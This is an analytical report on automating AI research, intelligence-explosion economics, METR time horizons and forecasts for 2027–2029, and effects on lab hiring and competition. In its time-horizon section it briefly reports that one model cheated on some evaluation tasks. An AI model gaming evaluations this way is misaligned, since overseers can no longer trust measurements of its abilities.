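Experiments already use most of the compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about \$5 billion on research compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

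MiniMax and Z.ai were behind the frontier and could learn from what others had tried, but they still spent roughly three to seven times as much on other research compute as on final training runs. This suggests knowing which ideas are good doesn't remove the need for experiments, although three companies are a small sample and the estimates are rough.

### Chips and staff in the accounts

Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three companies.

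| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Staff | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30%, including other costs | |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

The Anthropic figures are less certain than the others because they come from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year. Staff costs also include people who do no research, so the gap between research compute and researchers' pay is wider than it looks.

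The best source on OpenAI's spending is its audited accounts, which Zitron (2026) made public in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting \$34 Billion* and the Financial Times verified. According to Jacobs, in *OpenAI made \$13 billion in 2025 and lost \$21 billion doing it*, OpenAI spent \$19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from \$7.81 billion in 2024, and \$10.59 billion of the 2025 amount went to Microsoft. If the Microsoft payments were all for computing power, compute made up at least 55% of OpenAI's research and development spending that year.

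Staff are getting more expensive too. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to \$5.7 billion in Q1* reports that OpenAI's stock-based pay exceeded \$2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Part of the increase may come from a rising share price.

OpenAI plans to buy far more compute. In February 2026 it expected to spend \$665 billion on training and running models through 2030, nearly \$440 billion of it on training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds \$111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

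Compute is already the largest research expense. A laboratory's gain from additional labour could change, and it depends on whether labour can replace experiments.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

Economists usually describe progress in algorithms with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{\phi}F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the algorithms. If $A$ doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. The left side is the speed at which $A$ improves, and the constant $\theta$ is the overall productivity of research. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past discoveries affect the next one. If $\phi$ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. $K$ is compute for experiments, $L$ is research labour by people and AI, and $F$ combines them into research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers who work at the same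 time partly duplicate each other's work.

Whitfill and Wu use the constant-elasticity production function for $F$, with $\sigma$ now measuring how easily labour can replace experimental compute. Suppose compute and labour start with equal weights, and agents then increase labour 1,000-fold while experimental compute stays the same.

| $\sigma$ | Increase in research effort | Experimental compute's share of the value |
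| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | None | 100% |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 80% |
| 1 | 32 times | 50% |
| 2.58 | 330 times | 1% |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post on LessWrong, sets out the economists' objection to an explosion using a $\sigma$ of 0.83, at which even unlimited labour could increase research effort only 32-fold. In the first two rows, experimental compute becomes the main factor even though AI does nearly all the labour. In the last row, AI labour is the main factor, and the laboratory's fixed stock of experimental chips hardly matters.

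To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. If a laboratory keeps its costs as low as possible,

$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}+\text{constant}$$

where $H$ is the number of human staff, $w$ is their pay and $p$ is the price of compute. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. With a $\sigma$ of 2.58, the laboratory would use six times as much compute per researcher. With a $\sigma$ of zero, it would change nothing.

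Whitfill and Wu's first version of the model counts all research compute equally and gives the estimate of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes. Their second version counts how many frontier-size experiments could run on that compute, and gives −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that more labour is useless without more experiments.

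The answers differ because frontier models grew faster than chips became cheaper. A unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories shifted their spending toward compute, as they would if it could replace people. But a frontier-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if experiments had no substitute.

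The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, although the second version is meant to measure how laboratories trade those experiments against labour.

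Denain and Wu's estimate for the same year is very different, with OpenAI spending about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs. Much of the gap may arise because "training" can include runs that never lead to a released model. An error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

The first version's estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different calculation, which would make labour and compute complements in both versions.

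### Research that speeds itself up

Once AI does the research work, better algorithms also increase the amount of work that gets done, because the same chips can run more agents. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an agent that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the agent's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two agents. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two agents need 1.5 months, and the doubling after that takes just over a month.

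If the second doubling takes six papers instead, the two agents need three months, the next doubling takes 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. So progress speeds up if each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

In the general equation, the corresponding number is

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}$$

which is how many times the software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. When $r$ is above 1, research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates. Below 1, progress slows down even if AI does all the research.

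Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with the fall in compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. For two of the three fields, the 90% interval includes values below 1.

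Chan and colleagues calculate what these estimates would imply after full automation. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. If each doubling took 76% as long as the last, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. This calculation uses the average estimates of the separate exponents, including a $\lambda$ of 1.4. But a $\lambda$ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. With $\lambda$ at 1 and the same $r$, the tenfold speedup would take almost two years.

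The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. Language models use ideas from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work. Economists developed the equation for economies that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a research workforce that grows a thousandfold.

Compute creates a bigger problem for the estimates. In a second calculation, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff and compute instead of papers, and their figures give an $r$ of about 0.96. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. If $\sigma$ is 1 and compute for experiments stops growing, only the remaining third of research input can grow with the number of agents. This cuts every estimate of $r$ to a third, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

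If $\sigma$ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's equation allows an explosion only when $\phi$ is above 1. Ideas would then get easier to find as research advanced, and even a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

### Forethought's reply

Forethought accepts that a fixed stock of chips would slow research but doubts that it would stop the acceleration. With better algorithms, experiments need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

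Plentiful labour would improve the experiments too. Agents could think harder about which experiments to run, check each one for errors before it starts, and stop it once the result is clear. They could also work more on areas that need little compute, such as better prompts or tools for existing models.

This answer works only where small experiments predict large ones, because an agent can't reason its way to a result that appears only at full size. Forethought lowers its estimate of $r$ from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when hardware stays fixed, so even on its own figures an explosion is possible but far from certain.

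Some better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be of any use. The transformer, for example, brings large gains at high compute but fairly small ones at low compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

where $C$ is the ability of the model and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Raising $A$ further does nothing until the laboratory has more chips. Past estimates of $r$ come from years when compute was growing fast, so they may credit researchers with gains that depended on more chips.

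But laboratories may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for different improvements.

### Two models from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a laboratory must get from a slightly better model for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In simplified form, their condition is

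$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times e\times 6.5>1$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_R$ is the growth rate of research inputs, and $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The 6.5 means that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Both growth rates are roughly a tripling every year, so the first fraction is about 1 and $e$ must exceed 0.15. One more point must therefore bring about 15% more research.

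Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. If Claude had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive by the spring of 2026, as they reported then, each point would have raised their productivity by about 9%. Raising it by 15% a point would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration probably doesn't sustain itself yet, but that the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

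They also show that, in their model, $e$ should equal the agents' share of research spending multiplied by the gain in each agent's value from one more point. That gain was 15% to 30% in older data. For $e$ to pass 0.15, agents would have to account for more than half of all research spending if the gain is 30%, and practically all of it if the gain is 15%. On these figures, AI labour would have to become the largest research expense before progress could accelerate without more people or chips.

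Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that an explosion needs. Efficiency is how much work agents get from a given amount of compute on tasks they can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks they can do at all. Both have to improve, because efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks that only people can do, while capability gains alone spread a fixed amount of agents' work more thinly over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of $r$, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion.

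Tadepalli compares a 2.5-fold yearly improvement in efficiency with 2.4-fold growth in research staff, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, the calculation starts from METR's measure of the longest tasks that models complete half the time. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Excluding the progress that came from more compute, the return is 3.45.

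Both central estimates pass, but the one for efficiency only barely does. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and 49% of them led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on which values count as plausible. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

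Tadepalli's model includes the compute for running agents but not for experiments or final training runs. Accounting for experiments as Ho and Whitfill do would lower the efficiency return to well below 1. The 49% is therefore best read as a result about whether AI can replace human labour fast enough, assuming that experiments don't limit progress.

### Training time, chips and electricity

A laboratory also has to wait for training to finish. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* uses three months as a typical length for a new training run. If each generation had to help design the next, a laboratory could train at most four generations a year at that pace, however many AI agents it had.

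The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. Epoch AI expects this growth to end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months and extending them stops making economic sense. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so laboratories would then need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

Forethought points out that laboratories can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, they can cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain for a better model. They can also keep improving a model they have already trained, as Anthropic did when it built Claude Opus 5.5 on the same base model as Opus 5. Training time would then delay an explosion more than prevent it, unless most of the important improvements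 require training a new model from scratch.

Chips and data centres are harder to speed up with research, because factories and buildings take years to complete. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute. If that is right, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its present speed without growth in compute.

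Shortages of electricity, money or local consent could slow the growth of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth \$85 billion. Millions of AI researchers might find ways for a laboratory to use less power, but they couldn't make a town approve a data centre.

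Compute can also slow research without stopping it. If chips kept multiplying 3.3-fold a year, experiments and training runs could keep growing quickly. Progress would then depend mainly on how fast companies could build and power data centres, and much less on how many agents they ran.

### Automation and explosion can come apart

If agents take over all research labour, $r$ is 0.7, and software first doubles in a month, Forethought calculates that the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so there is no explosion, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year without any human input to the research.

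Acceleration can also begin while a laboratory still depends on people. In Tadepalli's model, AI never learns to do every research task. The share that only people can do keeps shrinking, but research would stop if those tasks weren't done. Progress still accelerates if both returns stay above 1. On the central estimates, each doubling of total research shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5, for example from 1% to 0.4%. With each doubling, the laboratory's maximum output with unlimited agents also rises about 11-fold, and hiring twice as many people would double that maximum again.

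## The case for and against two to three years

People who agree that AI will take over AI research can disagree by years about when. Two to three years from December 2026 is December 2028 to December 2029. Several prominent forecasts give earlier dates, but for different events, and only one of those events would meet the strong form of the claim.

### What each forecast predicts

In May 2026 Clark estimated at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. A system that could plausibly build its own successor would count. He thinks a small model could train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. Frontier models may take longer, because they cost far more and many people work extremely hard on them.

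OpenAI's goal is to build what it calls an automated researcher by March 2028. In autumn 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and it says that going further must depend on people keeping control.

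Elon Musk's forecast is bolder. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said in March 2026 that people were gradually becoming less involved in improving xAI's Grok models, and that full automation might come by the end of 2026, "but not later" than 2027.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, predicts a "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company has one when it would rather keep its AI and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR mentions that one of its own researchers made a simplified version of the group's model, which forecasts near-full automation of AI research.

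A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher might still get better results by keeping its people, so the strong form would be possible without being true. In October, OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%, which gives some idea of how far there is to go, since the answer would have to be 100% by the AI Futures Project's definition.

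| Forecast | Event | Date | Form of the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | xAI improves its models without people | 2027 at the latest | Strong |
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather lose all its researchers than its AI | Probably 2027 | Weak, with the strong form possible |
| OpenAI | An automated researcher works under human control | March 2028 | Weak |
| Clark | A system could build its successor alone | End of 2028, at least 60% likely | Strong form possible, if a company chose it |

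### What a time horizon measures

Clark's argument and many others lean on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. The blog emptysqua.re describes the original procedure. METR had people attempt software tasks, with extra pay for speed or success, and took the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of each task. Models then attempted the same tasks with no time limit. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which we can write as

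$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is how long the task takes a person, and $b$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is $h$, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes, and it fails at about half of them.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023 and GPT-5 one of 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview about 16 hours soon afterwards.

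Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and asks for figures at 95% or 99%. At 80%, Mythos Preview's horizon is only 4 hours. Its 50% and 80% figures both fit the curve with $b=1$. If the curve keeps that shape at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95% and 10 minutes at 99%.

How much the agents' failures matter depends on how long it takes to check their work. If a program can check the results, a laboratory can run five independent attempts at a task that agents complete half the time and have a 97% chance of at least one success. If a researcher has to read each attempt closely, reading the failed ones uses up the time that the agents were supposed to save.

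The measure is less reliable for long tasks because METR has few of them. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks, the horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these three figures robust.

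Adding longer tasks takes a lot of human work. Having three people attempt each of twenty 200-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work.

Forecasters have therefore started to infer horizons from other scores. Benjamin Todd, who founded the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam disputes this estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

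### Extending the trend

If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, then $m$ months after February 2026 it is

$$h=12\times 2^{m/d}\ \text{hours}$$

METR's original estimate of $d$ was about seven months. Progress since 2023 has been closer to one doubling every four months.

| Doubling time | February 2027 | February 2028 | February 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 96 hours | 770 hours | 6,100 hours |
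| 7 months | 39 hours | 130 hours | 420 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 130 hours is about three weeks of work for one person, 770 hours is between four and five months, and the 6,100 hours at the top right is about three years.

Nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate AI research. Toner and colleagues think AI would probably have to reliably complete tasks of several months or longer. Suppose this means three months of work, or 500 hours, at 80% reliability. On the same curve as before, the 50% horizon would have to be 2,000 hours. Models would reach that in July 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in the middle of 2030 if it doubles every seven.

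So a forecaster can move the date by two years by choosing a different stretch of the same graph. The starting point matters almost as much. Starting from 5 hours instead of 66 adds nearly four doublings, which take 15 months at the faster pace and 26 at the slower one.

Todd's estimate suggests a pace in between. If the best models went from 12 hours in February to about 35 in November, the horizon doubled roughly every six months. At that pace, models could do three-month tasks at 80% reliability in autumn 2029. But both the February and November numbers are uncertain, and Todd's figure leaves out models that companies have not released.

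The calculation also assumes that the pace stays constant. AI that speeds up research would shorten the doubling time, while a shortage of chips or good training tasks would lengthen it.

### Test tasks and real work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. But they question whether rapid progress on checkable tasks reveals much about open-ended ones, and how fast people and organisations can change.

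METR's tasks are all checkable, because software has to score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences from real work, most of which METR acknowledges. The tasks don't involve other agents, they rarely require a model to conserve a limited resource, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. In a laboratory, by contrast, an agent that launches the wrong experiment uses chip time that somebody else needed. Witkin also considers METR's sample of people small and biased.

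Internal company data give a rough idea of how much this matters. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The task lengths inferred from general capability scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. A task that counts as ten hours on METR's scale could then count as one hour at OpenAI.

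If the gap stays the same size, it delays automation but doesn't prevent it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace, which would move the projected date from July 2028 to March 2030. That would put automation outside the two-to-three-year window even if the trend on METR's tasks continued.

Naam argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures suggest that whether it is depends on the reliability we require. From March to October 2026, its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat these as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit the type of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, especially for estimating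 horizons so much shorter than the tasks, but the result is plausible. Agents may be learning to finish some long tasks while still failing at many short ones for reasons that have little to do with length.

Success also depends on the kind of work. Working alone, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving code for running finished models. All three are engineering, the part of AI research that people usually consider easiest to automate.

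METR has also tried a measure that doesn't use task length. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Each further 1% gain in speed takes people roughly \$2,500 worth of work. METR let six AI models each spend up to \$10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from \$0 to \$3,300. The best two improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%.

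These agents started from a program that people had already improved many times, much like a frontier company's own training code. But the models predate summer 2026, and only the two newest of the six achieved anything real, so the figure could rise quickly.

### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and nine were in universities. Seventeen described the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

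The researchers interviewed disagreed about the obstacles. In sixteen interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven researchers mentioned compute as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad, since AI can already produce as many ideas as anyone wants.

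Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while those in universities more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another, but the academics remembered decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. Neither group is neutral. Believers tend to join the companies, which need to impress investors, and academics told Field and colleagues that taking an intelligence explosion seriously could make a fellow academic look like a crackpot.

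Field and colleagues invited 182 people, so those who agreed to be interviewed may care about the subject more than most. The interviews took place before the coding agents of 2026, and some of the doubters may have changed their minds since.

Toner and colleagues found a similar split at their July 2025 workshop. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off early, and each side could explain away evidence for the other. People who expect fast progress blame a model's failure at a simple task, such as using a mouse, on the software around the model, while people who expect slow progress say that a newly mastered task was unusually easy to specify and check.

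In the interviews, a researcher at a frontier company guessed that models might need five more doublings to reach a 40-hour horizon. Todd estimates that they are nearly there. Yet people still choose the research at every laboratory that has published details, and the two sides are no closer to agreement.

Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas, and finally to setting a laboratory's strategy. They warn that evidence about the last stages may appear only shortly before full automation. This makes an early date hard to rule out, but it also makes fast progress in engineering weak evidence for one.

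### Why METR's assessment moved the dates

METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which persuaded several forecasters that the handover to AI was closer. Eli Lifland moved his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

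Those who think two to three years is plausible reply to the sceptics that AI doesn't have to do open-ended research alone to bring the date forward. If AI assistance is already making models improve much faster, their remaining weaknesses won't last as long. METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress in the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about this several times during the project and isn't confident.

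Lifland and colleagues forecast the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in uplift per point of model ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

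The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use figures from one company over about a year. The automation levels, for example, show that the share of research tasks Claude leads at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 50% in February 2027 and 100% in February 2028. But this projection leaves out the fact that Claude does these tasks under supervision. The trend is therefore good evidence that the weak form could come true at Anthropic within two years, but much weaker evidence about the strong form.

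The February 2027 date comes from a model that simulates many possible futures. Lifland and colleagues kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. With Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than 4% of the futures had reached that speed. The forecast therefore relies on the rare simulations that got the speedup right, from a model whose prediction had just been badly wrong. When the forecasters also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

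The case for 2027 also depends on whether METR's estimate is right and applies elsewhere. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI used a similar measure on its own models in November and found only a small increase in their rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If OpenAI's result is more typical, the case for 2027 is much weaker, though Clark's date could still hold.

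Some people who expect very fast progress also find 2027 too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He adds that forecasters who changed their dates because of METR should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already been describing the same acceleration.

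### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. In its *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025, AI passed the human level in mid-2027 and reached superintelligence by early 2028. In December, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. About three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group expected AI to surpass human researchers, a harder milestone, in 2027. Since these forecasts have shifted by years within twelve months, they could easily do so again.

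Lifland and colleagues calculate that, on METR's estimate, AI's effect on the pace of research is five months ahead of the original scenario. But in the scenario, AI could by now complete tasks that take several months of work, and even Todd's estimate of what it can complete is only about a week of work.

Kokotajlo's reputation comes partly from a 2021 essay about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it mostly right, although the blog's author helped write *AI 2027*. The essay predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. It also predicted a wave of AI-written propaganda that didn't happen.

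Forecasts of performance on checkable tasks have often been too cautious. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that by early March her mid-January prediction about time horizons already looked too low. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two successive generations of models that exceeded its author's expectations. Cotra may since have overcorrected. Clark reports that Cotra thought it reasonable to expect a 100-hour horizon by the end of 2026, which is about three times Todd's November estimate.

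OpenAI met its goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, but the company set the goal itself, defined an intern's work as well-defined tasks under human direction, and judged the result. In July, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. In October, the company's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. We can't tell whether that is poor for an intern without the same figure for human interns.

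OpenAI will presumably also judge whether it has an automated researcher in March 2028. Outsiders could check that judgment if the company published beforehand which tasks the system must complete, how often it must succeed and how much help people may give it.

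## What would change in AI development

If agents did most of the work of building models, the laboratories' own staff would be affected first. Anthropic has already started to change how it hires.

### Fewer junior hires in a growing company

The junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, and the junior share of all its technical staff from 21% to 14%, according to NDTV. Yet the company tripled in size in a year.

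Suppose Anthropic had 1,000 technical staff, 210 of them junior, and then hired 2,000 more, 180 of them junior. If nobody left or was promoted, it would now have 390 juniors, nearly twice as many as before, but they would make up only 13% of the staff, down from 21%. So the falling share doesn't mean that Anthropic dismissed junior staff. But junior jobs do become harder to get, because a company that cuts the junior share of its hires from 27% to 9% has to hire three times as many people to offer the same number of junior jobs.

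In an April survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Claude had increasingly taken over writing code and finding bugs, the work many junior engineers start with. Hiring managers now care more about independence and judgement than about specific technical expertise.

Anthropic tripled its staff, so it probably considers people more than a minor input, although some of the growth may have been in sales and other work outside research. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), revenue per employee rose from \$1.4 million in September 2025 to over \$6.6 million a year later. The increase is weak evidence about research, because it mostly reflects how much customers pay to use Claude.

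Hiring fewer juniors could eventually leave laboratories short of experienced researchers. People probably develop research judgement partly by running small experiments and finding out why they failed, and agents now do much of that work. Juniors may also learn less from colleagues. Some staff told Anthropic they had fewer chances to mentor others because people now take questions to Claude first. One company can hire experienced people from elsewhere, but that wouldn't fix a shortage across the whole industry.

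If agents develop good research judgement before today's senior researchers retire, the shortage may not slow research. But it would still matter for safety. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems in it.

### Talent, chips and unreleased models

Laboratories have competed fiercely for a small number of people. Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* mentions reports that Meta had offered \$100 million signing bonuses. It also quotes Tom Davidson of Forethought, who thought that fewer than a hundred top researchers might be behind the biggest innovations. A company that has fallen behind can hire some of these people and gain what they know. If agents could do the same work, a laboratory would gain less from such hires and more from buying chips.

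Most organisations can't afford chips on this scale. Anthropic had \$900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, \$70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest is spread over the years to 2045. The company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was \$33.2 billion. Some of the chips will serve customers rather than research, but a laboratory without similar backing couldn't run experiments on the same scale.

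Even a rival with enough money to buy chips can't rent a model that its competitor hasn't released. In 2025, researchers told the publication Transformer that the companies' best internal models were probably only one release ahead of the public ones, since investors want proof of a lead. Davidson expected this gap to grow once internal models did most of the research, because releasing them would help competitors.

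Anthropic used several unreleased models in its research this autumn, and The Indian Express attributes the company's acceleration to them. The models may just have been awaiting release, since Anthropic released two new versions of Claude in November. Anthropic has \$70.7 billion to pay within a year, so it can't easily afford to keep its best product off the market. But it could sell a slightly weaker model and keep the strongest for its own researchers.

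Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. If closed models start improving twice as fast and the lag stays at four months, the gap in ability doubles. If open models instead keep improving at the old pace, the gap after a year will equal 16 months of progress at that pace. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much open developers can learn from the leaders' public models, for example by distillation. They can learn much less from models that the leaders keep private.

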